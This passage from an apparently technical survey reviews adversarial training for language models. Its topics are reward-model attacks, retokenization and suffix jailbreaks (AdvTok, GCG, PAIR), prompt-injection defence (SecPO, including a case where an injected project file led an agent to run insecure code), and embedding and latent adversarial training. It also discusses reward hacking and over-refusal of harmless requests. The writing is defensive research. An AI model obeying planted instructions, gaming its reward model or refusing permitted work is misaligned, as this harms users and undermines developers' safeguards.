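Transfer in the opposite direction depended on the model. Insertion training helped the reward model against all three editing attacks, more than PGD did, but made no real difference to the retriever and left the reranker slightly easier to attack. The reason is unclear, because the models also differ in size (the retriever has 110 million parameters and the reward model 3 billion), architecture and training data.

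But size alone doesn't explain robustness. Tamber and colleagues also attacked three reward models from the Skywork series, which were trained on 26 million pairs of responses with one marked as better and, as far as they know, had no adversarial training. HotFlip succeeded against 86.3% of the attacked responses for the 1-billion-parameter model, 68.3% for the 3-billion model and 88.0% for the 8-billion model. The 3-billion model's rate equals that of the reward model trained against HotFlip at medium strength. A much larger amount of ordinary training data may therefore help as much as adversarial training, but not reliably, since HotFlip succeeded more often against the other two models.

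### Using the hardened reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a chatbot writes responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This works like an attack on the reward model, because the chatbot can learn to write responses that score well without being good, a problem called reward hacking. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes earlier work which found that the true quality of responses falls predictably as the chatbot moves away from its starting point.

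Tamber and colleagues trained a Llama chatbot with 8 billion parameters, using either an ordinary reward model or one hardened with the combined method. The chatbot drifted less from its starting point with the hardened reward model. They also used another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to compare the chatbots' responses to 1,774 prompts. With the stronger of two penalties on drift, the chatbot trained with the medium-strength hardened reward model won 46.1% of comparisons against the one trained with the ordinary reward model and lost 39.9%, and the rest were ties. With the weaker penalty, it won 46.3% and lost 42.6%.

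The hardened reward model was also slightly more accurate on unaltered responses (67.8% against 66.9%), which could explain part of the improvement. But a reward model given stronger adversarial training was only 67.1% accurate, and the chatbot trained with it did about as well, so robustness itself probably helped. The gains are small, and a language-model judge may share some of the reward model's weaknesses, so human ratings would be better evidence.

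### Splitting the same text into different tokens

An attacker can sometimes change the tokens without changing the text. A tokenizer might split "Hotwire a car" into "Hot", "wire", " a" and " car", but the pieces "H", "ot", "w", "ire", " a", " c" and "ar" spell the same request. Giving a model an alternative split like this is called retokenization. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) studied how it affects safety training in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*. Unlike swapping in a synonym, which may change the correct label, retokenization leaves the correct response the same because the text is identical. The attacker must be able to control the tokens, which is possible with open-weight models and with services that accept token IDs as input.

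OLMo 2, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, gave no unsafe responses to the harmful requests tested when they were split into tokens in the usual way. AdvTok, which searches for splits that elicit harmful responses, made it comply with 40.0% of them. Random splits with 21 to 40 extra tokens succeeded 22.8% of the time.

Wolf and colleagues used consistency training to teach the model to respond the same way to every split. A frozen copy of the model reads the usual tokens, while the model in training reads those tokens and eight random splits. For each version, the algorithm measures the difference $d$ between the two models' next-word probabilities. The loss for one prompt is

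$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(d_0 + d_{(1)} + d_{(2)}\right),$$

where $d_0$ is the difference on the usual tokens and $d_{(1)}$ and $d_{(2)}$ are the two largest differences among the random splits. No one has to supply correct answers, because the model learns from its own earlier behaviour. A variant matches the models' internal activations at the end of the prompt instead of their output probabilities.

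Matching the outputs cut AdvTok's success rate from 40.0% to 2.0% in the main experiment, where the training splits used 3.6 times the usual number of tokens. With less thorough splits, which increased the number of tokens by only 28% on average, the rate was 16.5%.

The protection also transferred to random typos, which the training never included. Replacing eight characters in each harmful request raised the original model's rate of unsafe responses from 0% to 19.5%. After training, the rate was 0% with output matching and 1.0% with activation matching. Typos, like the edits used in training, break words into unfamiliar pieces, so the model had in effect been trained on similar inputs. The improvement didn't come just from refusing more often, because the refusal rate on ordinary instructions with typos stayed the same. That rate did rise by 6.4 points on harmless requests written to look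 dangerous.

This transfer depended on including harmful requests in the training data. When Wolf and colleagues trained only on harmless ones, AdvTok still succeeded 31.5% of the time, and typos produced unsafe responses to 26.5% of requests, more than before training. A simple classifier applied to the model's activations helps explain why. It detected every harmful request with the usual tokens but only 31.7% of them under AdvTok. Output matching raised that figure to 92.1% when the training data included harmful requests, but only to 33.3% when it didn't.

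Results were less consistent for attacks that search for harmful changes to the text. The next table compares Charmer, which could change up to 20 characters, with BEAST, which added 40 tokens to the end of the request.

| Model | Training | AdvTok | Charmer | BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | None | 32.0% | 48.0% | 41.0% |
| | Output matching | 0.5% | 17.0% | 22.5% |
| | Activation matching | 1.5% | 36.5% | 17.0% |
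| Gemma 3, 4B | None | 38.5% | 8.5% | 46.5% |
| | Output matching | 9.5% | 3.5% | 73.5% |
| | Activation matching | 4.0% | 15.5% | 24.5% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | None | 40.0% | 50.0% | 65.5% |
| | Output matching | 2.8% | 41.6% | 81.6% |
| | Activation matching | 3.2% | 46.7% | 45.5% |

Output matching lowered Charmer's success rate on all three models, but on OLMo the drop was only 8.4 points, not much more than the sampling error for 200 requests. The same model had resisted random typos almost perfectly, so resistance to random noise is again a poor guide to resistance to edits an attacker chooses. Activation matching made Gemma easier to attack with Charmer.

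Training again did not reliably protect against added text. Output matching made BEAST much more successful on Gemma and OLMo. Activation matching reduced its success on all three models, but the result for Gemma is doubtful because 41% of its responses under BEAST were degenerate text, such as one repeated word, which Wolf and colleagues did not count as successful attacks. Activation matching also lowered Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 54 points and Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 29. Both methods lowered OLMo's accuracy on each of these tests by 3 to 5 points.

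## Can large language models be trained on generated text attacks?

Adversarial training for a large language model usually aims to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Because the model writes a reply instead of choosing a label, both the attack and the loss change.

### An attacker who can write anything

An attack on a film-review classifier has to leave the review's sentiment intact, but a jailbreak can contain any text. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that people don't check the inputs to a language model, so attackers gain little by hiding their changes. The model's context length limits the attack, but it is usually too large to matter. Jain and colleagues therefore propose limiting the attacker's computation instead,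 measured in model runs. Their tests allowed 513,000 runs across two models. They estimate that the GCG attack takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers.

Label changes are less of a problem here than in the classifier research, because instructions for committing fraud are harmful however the request was worded. The difficult part is judging whether the model's reply is harmful. For *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to do this, and it agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time. For most behaviours, HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to comply, even if its answer contains mistakes, so that a model doesn't look safe just because it is incompetent.

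### Raising one reply and lowering another

Each training example pairs a harmful request $x$ with a harmful reply $y_h$, typically the opening of an answer that complies, and a safe reply $y_s$, typically a refusal. The attack looks for added text $s$ that makes the harmful reply as probable as possible. In HarmBench's version, training then minimizes

$$-\log p_\theta(y_s \mid x+s)\;-\;\log\big(1-p_\theta(y_h \mid x+s)\big)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u).$$

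The first term raises the probability of the safe reply, and the second lowers the probability of the harmful reply. The third is the ordinary loss on a harmless request $x_u$ with a good answer $y_u$, which keeps the model useful. Jain and colleagues found that a model trained only on harmful prompts quickly learned to refuse everything.

If the harmful reply has a probability of 0.9, the second term is about 2.3. At 0.1 it is about 0.11, and at 0.001 it is about 0.001, so the term has little effect once the harmful reply is improbable.

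This differs slightly from the min-max objective used for classifiers, in which the attack raises the same loss that training lowers. The attack here raises the probability of one chosen reply, and the model might learn to avoid that reply but still comply using different wording.

### Training on human-written prompts

Jain and colleagues wanted to train on optimized attacks but considered it infeasible because generating a single attack string could take hours on several GPUs. Instead, they mixed harmful prompts written by people into the data used to train a model to follow instructions. These prompts, each paired with a refusal as the correct answer, made up 20% of the training samples. They started from LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, and Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that already follows instructions.

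| Starting model | Harmful prompts | Success without an attack | Success with GCG text added | Win rate on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | None | 95% | 96% | 48.5% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 94% | 96% | 45.0% |
| Alpaca | 20% | 89% | 95% | 47.4% |

The training had little effect. Even without an attack, the best model still complied with 89% of the harmful requests. This data was therefore too weak to teach the models to refuse, and the experiment provides little evidence about training on optimized attacks.

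A second version also lowered the probability of the harmful replies in the dataset. The model then repeated "cannot" or "harm" in response to most instructions. When harmful prompts were reduced to 10% or 5% of the samples, it repeated a single token for almost every prompt. One likely cause is that this version performed gradient ascent on the ordinary loss, which has no upper limit. Training could keep increasing that loss by making the harmful replies less probable, even if this damaged the model's other abilities. HarmBench's term avoids this problem because it levels off at zero.

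### R2D2 keeps its attacks between steps

Mazeika and colleagues made training on GCG attacks affordable with a method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2. GCG needs about 20 minutes on an A100 GPU to build one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model. R2D2 avoids starting again for every batch by keeping a pool of 180 unfinished attacks. At each training step, the algorithm:

1. draws eight attacks from the pool;
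2. improves each with five GCG steps against the current model;
3. updates the model with the three-part loss above;
4. returns the improved attacks to the pool.

After every 50 updates, the method resets 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The idea comes from work on fast adversarial training for image classifiers, including that of Shafahi and colleagues.

The run had 500 steps and took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. It used 4,000 attacks, counting repeats. Building all of them from scratch, at 20 minutes each, would have taken about 1,330 GPU-hours.

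Mazeika and colleagues trained a version of Mistral 7B this way and compared it with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base. The table gives attack success rates for both models and for Llama 2 7B Chat, whose developers had trained it against several rounds of attacks written by people.

| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| Gumbel-softmax search | 62.8% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
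| AutoDAN (evolves human-written jailbreaks) | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| PAIR (a language model rewrites the request) | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP (rewriting with a branching search) | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

The model trained with R2D2 resisted GCG better than any other model tested, but the training barely helped against PAIR and TAP, which produce fluent text instead of strings of odd tokens. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that adversarial training may need to include several different attacks. Llama 2 was much harder to break with fluent rewrites, though no experiment isolates which part of its training was responsible.

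Zephyr is also an easy model to improve on, because its developers didn't train it to avoid harmful outputs. On the 200 standard behaviours, it complied with 83.0% of requests without any attack, compared with 1.0% for R2D2. Ordinary refusal training would probably have produced some of R2D2's gain, so a version of Zephyr trained to refuse unaltered requests would have been a better baseline.

On MT-Bench, which tests conversation and general knowledge, R2D2 scored 6.0 and Mistral 7B Instruct scored 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues describe this as preserving general performance, but MT-Bench isn't designed to detect over-refusal, which R2D2 showed in later tests.

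### Short suffixes against longer ones

GCG appends its tokens to the request as a suffix. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take more memory and time to optimize. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies whether training on short suffixes protects a model against long ones.

Their theorem is about a much simpler system, a transformer with a single layer of linear attention that solves regression problems. Its input contains $N$ example pairs, in which each number $y_i$ is a fixed linear function of a vector $x_i$. From these, the model has to predict $y$ for a new vector. The attacker adds $M$ more pairs at the end and may shift each of their vectors by a limited distance. If the model trains with $M_{\text{train}}$ such pairs and faces $M_{\text{test}}$ of them later, its expected error under attack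 is at most

$$O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates in each vector. The last term stays the same if $M_{\text{train}}$ grows with the square root of $M_{\text{test}}$. For example, an attack four times as long requires training suffixes only twice as long.

The result describes how the required length grows, but it doesn't show that short suffixes work as well as long ones. With $N$ and $M_{\text{test}}$ both at 100, the last term is 10,000 times larger for training suffixes of length 10 than for length 100, ignoring constants. The formula is only an upper limit on the error, and the attack in the theorem shifts vectors continuously instead of choosing tokens. Fu and colleagues argue that this setting is similar enough to token attacks for the theorem to be a useful guide, but the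 case for real models depends on their experiments.

One study trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked each model with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. The training loss had a term for safe replies and a term for ordinary data, but omitted the term that lowers the probability of the harmful reply. For all five models, GCG's success rate rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the suffix lengths used in the attack and in training, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of suffix attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every setting.

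The correlation was less consistent for attacks not used in training. It was significant for only some models under BEAST and GCQ. AmpleGCG and a version of AutoDAN almost never succeeded after training, so length made little difference.

Shortening the suffix reduces training time less than proportionally. Depending on the model, training took 18.4 to 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes, 11.7 to 13.8 hours with 20 tokens, and about nine or ten hours with five.

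Longer suffixes also didn't help much against fluent rewrites. The table shows success rates for PAIR and for DeepInception, which puts the request inside a fictional scenario.

| Training suffix | PAIR: Vicuna 7B | PAIR: Qwen2.5 7B | DeepInception: Vicuna 7B | DeepInception: Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 71% | 76% | 89% |
| 5 tokens | 53% | 20% | 39% | 0% |
| 10 tokens | 48% | 17% | 15% | 0% |
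| 20 tokens | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 tokens | 55% | 26% | 0% | 0% |

Training on the shortest suffixes greatly reduced PAIR's success, but training on longer ones reduced it no further. The models may have become more willing to refuse in general, which would help against any attack, and learned little about fluent rewrites like PAIR's. Training also made the models less useful on ordinary instructions. Their win rates against Davinci003, an early OpenAI model and a low standard for comparison, fell but stayed close to or above 50%.

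### How costs grow with model size

Larger models are not reliably safer by default. Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within six model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* covers a wider range, from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, but mostly tests classifiers built from language models. On IMDB reviews, GCG succeeded against the smallest Pythia model nearly every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

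The study then trained Pythia models of up to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion against GCG. In each round, it added 200 new attacks on the current model to a growing pool, then trained the model on a mix of 1,000 attacked and clean examples. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more total computation, because each round took much more.

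To compare attack with defence, the researchers measured how much computation an attacker needs to fool a spam classifier 2% of the time. If $C_D$ is the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker's cost $C_A$ grows roughly as

$$C_A \propto C_D^{\,k}, \qquad k < 1.$$

If $k$ were 0.5, for example, four times as much training would only double the computation an attack needs. At every size studied, the attacker could therefore keep up by increasing computation more slowly than the defender. But the curves also shifted in the defender's favour as models grew. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model could take more computation than defending it. This extrapolates from classifiers, and the experiments did not include adversarial training of models that write replies. The attacker also has to spend computation on every text, while the defender trains only once.

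Robustness to GCG carried over to BEAST, a weaker attack, in models of all sizes. All the training attacks were suffixes, and robustness carried over less well to attacks in other positions. When the added tokens came 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. The models had probably learned partly where to expect an attack, and training on attacks in varied positions might prevent this.

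### SecPO: training agents to ignore planted instructions

The largest gains from training on generated text attacks come from work on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads. The user is harmless, so the agent should carry on with the user's task instead of refusing. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (October 2026) train models to do this. They assume that the software labels every message as a trusted instruction or as untrusted data.

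This setting makes it easy to produce the correct replies, with no labeling by hand. Chen and colleagues take an ordinary instruction with some data and insert another instruction into the data. The good reply $y_w$ is what the undefended model writes when the data is clean, and the bad reply $y_l$ is what it writes when given only the inserted instruction.

The best earlier defence of this kind, Meta-SecAlign, used the same kind of pairs with simple, fixed attack templates. It trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that makes one reply more probable relative to another while keeping the model close to a reference model. SecPO keeps the formula and changes one input:

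$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{p_0(y_w \mid x_{\text{ref}})}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{p_0(y_l \mid x_{\text{ref}})}\right]\right).$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $p_0$ is the undefended model, $x_{\text{inj}}$ is the attacked input, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. DPO uses the attacked text as the reference input $x_{\text{ref}}$, so training compares the model with one on which the attack already succeeds. SecPO instead uses the clean text, on which the undefended model behaves well.

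Suppose the model in training gives the good and bad replies the same log-probability, a difference of 0, so it is still easy to fool. On the attacked text, the undefended model gives the bad reply a log-probability 50 units higher, a difference of −50. Moving from −50 to 0 counts as a large improvement under DPO, so the loss is only about 0.007. SecPO uses the undefended model's difference on the clean text, where the good reply is 80 units higher. Because 0 is far below 80, the loss is about 8 and training continues to change the model strongly. In a comparison on the same data, the log-probability of the bad replies fell to about −400 with DPO and about −700 with SecPO.

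For any single example, the SecPO and DPO losses push the parameters in the same direction, but SecPO gives more weight to examples in which the injection strongly affected the undefended model. Raising DPO's learning rate would not do this, because it would increase the weight of every example equally.

### Searching 240 attacks for every example

Chen and colleagues also replaced the fixed templates with attacks generated against the model being trained. For each example, they ran eight PAIR searches of 30 rounds each. In every round, a Gemini model proposed new wordings, the model being trained answered them, and another Gemini model scored from 1 to 10 how far each answer followed the planted instruction. The scores and comments guided the next round. They trained on the highest-scoring wording, whether or not the attack had succeeded.

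The rounds must run in sequence, but the examples in a batch are independent, so the system sends the requests for the whole batch at once. This suits software built to serve many users. For 19,157 examples, the search needed about 4.6 million answers from the model being trained. Training Llama 3.1 8B took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs.

That is 288 GPU-hours, not counting the Gemini models, which ran on Google's servers. Chen and colleagues rejected gradient-based attacks as too slow because the fastest take about one GPU-minute per example. At that speed, one attack per example would take about 320 GPU-hours, so computing time may be less of an obstacle than they suggest.

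Attacks made against Llama were saved and used to train Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, in seven hours on eight GPUs. The table shows attack success rates on SEP, a benchmark of instructions with planted text. The genetic and TAP attacks had 800 attempts per example, while PISmith, which trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning, had 10.

| Model and attack | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | DPO with searched attacks | SecPO with searched attacks |
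|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, genetic | 100.0% | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama, TAP | 100.0% | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama, PISmith | 98.7% | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, genetic | 100.0% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen, TAP | 100.0% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen, PISmith | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

The stronger attacks and the new loss both contribute to the improvement. On Llama, most of it comes from the stronger attacks, while on Qwen the new loss accounts for more of it under the genetic attack. The defended models' average scores on six tests of ordinary ability stayed within about a point of the undefended models' scores.

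The Qwen result suggests that saved attacks can work better than Ivgi and Berant found with classifiers, where attacks saved from an old model were much less effective than fresh ones. With SecPO, saved attacks protected Qwen about as well as fresh attacks protected Llama. The two models differ in size and design, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the saved attacks also helped with another training method, SecOPD, reducing the genetic attack's success rate from 86.7% to 34.4%.

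### Results on agent tasks

The protection carried over to agents using tools, although none of the training examples involved one. On AgentDojo, with up to 800 attempts per task, the genetic attack succeeded on 81.3% of tasks against undefended Qwen, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against SecPO. Without an attack, the SecPO model completed 90.7% of tasks, compared with 89.7% for the undefended model.

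This test had only 80 pairs of user task and attack, so 8.8% means seven successful attacks, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6% to 17.2%. The difference from Meta-SecAlign is still far too large to be chance. A larger test, DTaP, used 1,838 fixed attacks, which succeeded 45.9% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 7.6% against SecPO.

A successful AgentDojo attack also cost more against SecPO, averaging $34.90 compared with $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign, though the SecPO average comes from only seven successes.

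The attacks that still worked usually presented the planted instruction as a necessary part of the user's task. In one case, the attacker claimed in a project file that the tests would pass only if the agent wrote and ran an extra piece of insecure code. The agent did so and also completed the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent completed the user's task too, so the user might not notice the attack.

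PAIR, TAP and the genetic attack all use a language model to reword instructions, so good results against the last two are weaker evidence of broad robustness than they would be if the three attacks were less alike. Two other tests help to fill this gap. GCG, with full access to Llama's weights, succeeded 15.4% of the time after SecPO training with fixed attacks and 5.8% after training with searched ones. Instructions written on images, which the training never included, failed against the SecPO version of Qwen even with 1,600 attempts per task, but succeeded 77% to 100% of the time against Meta-SecAlign on the same tests.

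The method doesn't cover jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, or cases where the agent can't tell trusted text from untrusted. Chen and colleagues also trained and tested Qwen with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

### A small test of embedding perturbations

Before choosing text attacks, Chen and colleagues tried a search in embedding space that needed less compute. They added ten adjustable vectors to each planted instruction, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". They then used five or ten gradient steps to adjust the vectors so that the bad reply became more probable, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the result with DPO. They tried three positions for the vectors with each number of steps, which gave six configurations. The table shows attack success on SEP's fixed attacks and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

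| Position of the vectors | Attack success: 5 steps | Attack success: 10 steps | MMLU-Pro: 5 steps | MMLU-Pro: 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random gaps | 7.0% | 4.4% | 45.3% | 40.4% |
| Between sentences | 3.3% | 2.2% | 45.2% | 25.9% |
| End of the instruction | 4.4% | 2.2% | 46.7% | 38.9% |

Training on fixed text attacks, without any search, gave an attack success rate of 1.8% and an MMLU-Pro score of 46.7%. None of the six configurations was more secure, and taking more gradient steps improved security only by making the model less capable.

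This is weak evidence against embedding-space training in general. The experiment combined it only with DPO, the loss that SecPO was designed to replace. The test attacks were also fixed templates like those used to train the baseline, which favours the baseline. The genetic attack broke Meta-SecAlign, which scored 1.8% here, 89.1% of the time, so a low score on this test is little evidence that a model can resist an attacker who searches for prompts that work.

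## Does embedding-space training protect large language models against text attacks?

In the small experiment that preceded SecPO, embedding perturbations offered no advantage over fixed text attacks. The results against jailbreaks are better. Embedding-space training makes chat models much harder to break with GCG and takes far less computation than training on generated text. However, it often makes models refuse harmless requests, and its measured benefit varies widely between papers.

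The best-known method is continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. CAT is meant to stop jailbreaks, whereas FreeLB and SMART mainly improved accuracy on ordinary text.

### How CAT and CAPO work

As in R2D2, each training example has a harmful request $x$, a harmful reply $y_h$ and a safe reply $y_s$. In CAT, the safe reply is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The method leaves the words of the request alone and adds a perturbation $\delta$ to their embeddings. The search takes ten steps, each of which makes the harmful reply more likely:

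$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(y_h \mid x + \delta^t)\big).$$

No token's embedding may move further than a radius $\epsilon$. Xhonneux and colleagues set $\epsilon$ as a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings, using 0.05 or 0.075 for their three 7-billion-parameter models. A typical token swap moves an embedding much further, so the region within $\epsilon$ excludes nearly all the texts an attacker could write, and only experiments can show whether the training helps against them.

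Training then minimizes

$$-\tfrac12 \log p_\theta(y_s \mid x+\delta)\;+\;\tfrac12 \log p_\theta(y_h \mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u),$$

where the last term is the same loss on harmless requests as in R2D2. The second term has no lower limit, a likely cause of the failures in Jain and colleagues' experiments, so CAT adds cut-offs. In most of the experiments, once the refusal loss fell below 0.5 or the harmful reply's log-probability fell below −5, reducing them further brought almost no benefit. If these are averages per token, they correspond to token probabilities of about 61% for the refusal and 0.7% for the harmful reply. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried HarmBench's version of the second term, which levels off by itself, but found no settings that made a model both robust and useful.

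A second method in the same paper, CAPO, needs no harmless training data. It compares the model in training with the original model $p_0$:

$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_s \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y_s \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_h \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y_h \mid x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

$h$ measures how far training has shifted the model's preference towards the refusal. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the loss is zero when $h$ is 2 and grows on either side, so training does not encourage ever stronger refusals. The original model receives the unperturbed request, an approach later used in SecPO for text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues found that training became unstable when they also perturbed the original model's input.

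### Results on five models

The table gives attack success rates and the share of 40 harmless requests that each model answered.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | None | 25.0% | 12.5% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5.0% | 2.5% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| | CAPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemma (2B) | None | 70.0% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
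| | CAT | 5.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 100% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5.0% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Mistral (7B) | None | 87.5% | 65.0% | 90.0% | 100% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr (7B) | None | 75.0% | 60.0% | 87.5% | 100% |
| | CAT | 5.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 99% |
| | R2D2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 42.5% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | None | 42.5% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% |

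GCG became much less successful against every model, although none of them had trained on altered text. Results for PAIR, which writes fluent prompts, were less consistent. CAT didn't lower PAIR's success rate on Phi-3-Mini and lowered it only slightly on Mistral. CAPO stopped all three attacks on Phi-3-Mini, but a prompt that first showed the model 64 examples of compliance still worked 17.5% of the time.

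The gains seem to come from the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with the CAPO loss but without perturbations, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 percentage points in either direction. R2D2's tests had no such control.

Each success rate comes from only 40 HarmBench prompts, so a single prompt changes it by 2.5 percentage points. Even if an attack fails on all 40, its true success rate could be as high as about 9% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. But their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size would have with only four data points, so the correlation is weak evidence that one loss can substitute for the other.

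### How much computation CAT saves

Updating one attack in R2D2 takes 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes. CAT and CAPO take ten of each, so R2D2's attack needs 128.5 times as many passes. Over all of training, Xhonneux and colleagues count 165.6 million passes for R2D2, 299 times as many as for CAPO and about 708 times as many as for CAT.

The difference in running time is smaller. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), who retested several of these methods in *MixAT*, trained Zephyr with CAT in about 13 A100 GPU-hours. That is roughly a tenth of the 128 that Mazeika and colleagues reported for R2D2, also on A100s. The gap in time is probably so much narrower than the gap in passes because most of R2D2's passes only test candidate texts, and a GPU can process many of those at once.

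CAPO lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points with a one-step search, compared with 52.5 points with a ten-step search, though the model lost slightly more accuracy on ordinary tests with the one-step search.

### Refusing harmless requests

Chat models normally receive each message inside a template, with markers that separate the user's words from the model's reply. Common tests such as MMLU leave the template out, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that this can hide over-refusal. With the template, the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused harmful commands but complied with harmful requests phrased as polite questions. It had apparently learned to refuse the style of HarmBench's prompts, which are mostly commands. On 40 harmless commands in that style, it answered 42.5%, while Zephyr trained with CAT answered nearly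 all of them.

Other tests show that CAT has a similar problem. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions into the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 and the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217. Ordinary Zephyr refused none. Dékány and colleagues used XSTest, which includes 250 harmless requests to test for over-refusal. Ordinary Zephyr answered 98.8% of them, the CAT version 50.8% and the R2D2 model 33.6%.

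### Perturbing hidden layers

CAT changes only the vectors that enter the network. Latent adversarial training, or LAT, changes vectors that the network computes on the way to its answer. If $f$ stands for the layers before the perturbation and $g$ for the layers after it, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) argues that deeper layers represent concepts more abstractly, so a failure that is hard to trigger by searching through texts may be easier to trigger in those layers. Training can then fix the failure without anyone finding the text that causes it.

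Casper and colleagues got modest results on text. They trained a DeBERTa classifier to detect descriptions of people being injured and tested it on misleading texts written by people. On a measure that combines clean and robust performance, LAT's improvement was 1.1% greater than embedding-space training's. They also tried to remove trojans (planted phrases that trigger a fixed output) from Llama 2. LAT removed them better than embedding-space training with one dataset and worse with another. In some settings, both methods, and even random perturbations, further entrenched the trojans. Casper and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks.

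In that version, the search looks only for perturbations that raise the loss. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead aimed the search at a specific harmful reply, as CAT does. They perturbed four hidden layers at once and combined this with embedding perturbations and refusal training. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B. In prefilling, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply.

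| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 63.9% |
| With embedding and hidden-layer perturbations | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 61.3% |

The table doesn't separate the effect of perturbing embeddings from that of perturbing hidden layers. On Llama 2, embedding perturbations alone reduced PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0% and GCG's from 16.8% to 1.9%, so perturbing hidden layers could lower these rates by only a few more points. The combined method needed less than a 700th of R2D2's passes and about a 36th of its GPU-hours.

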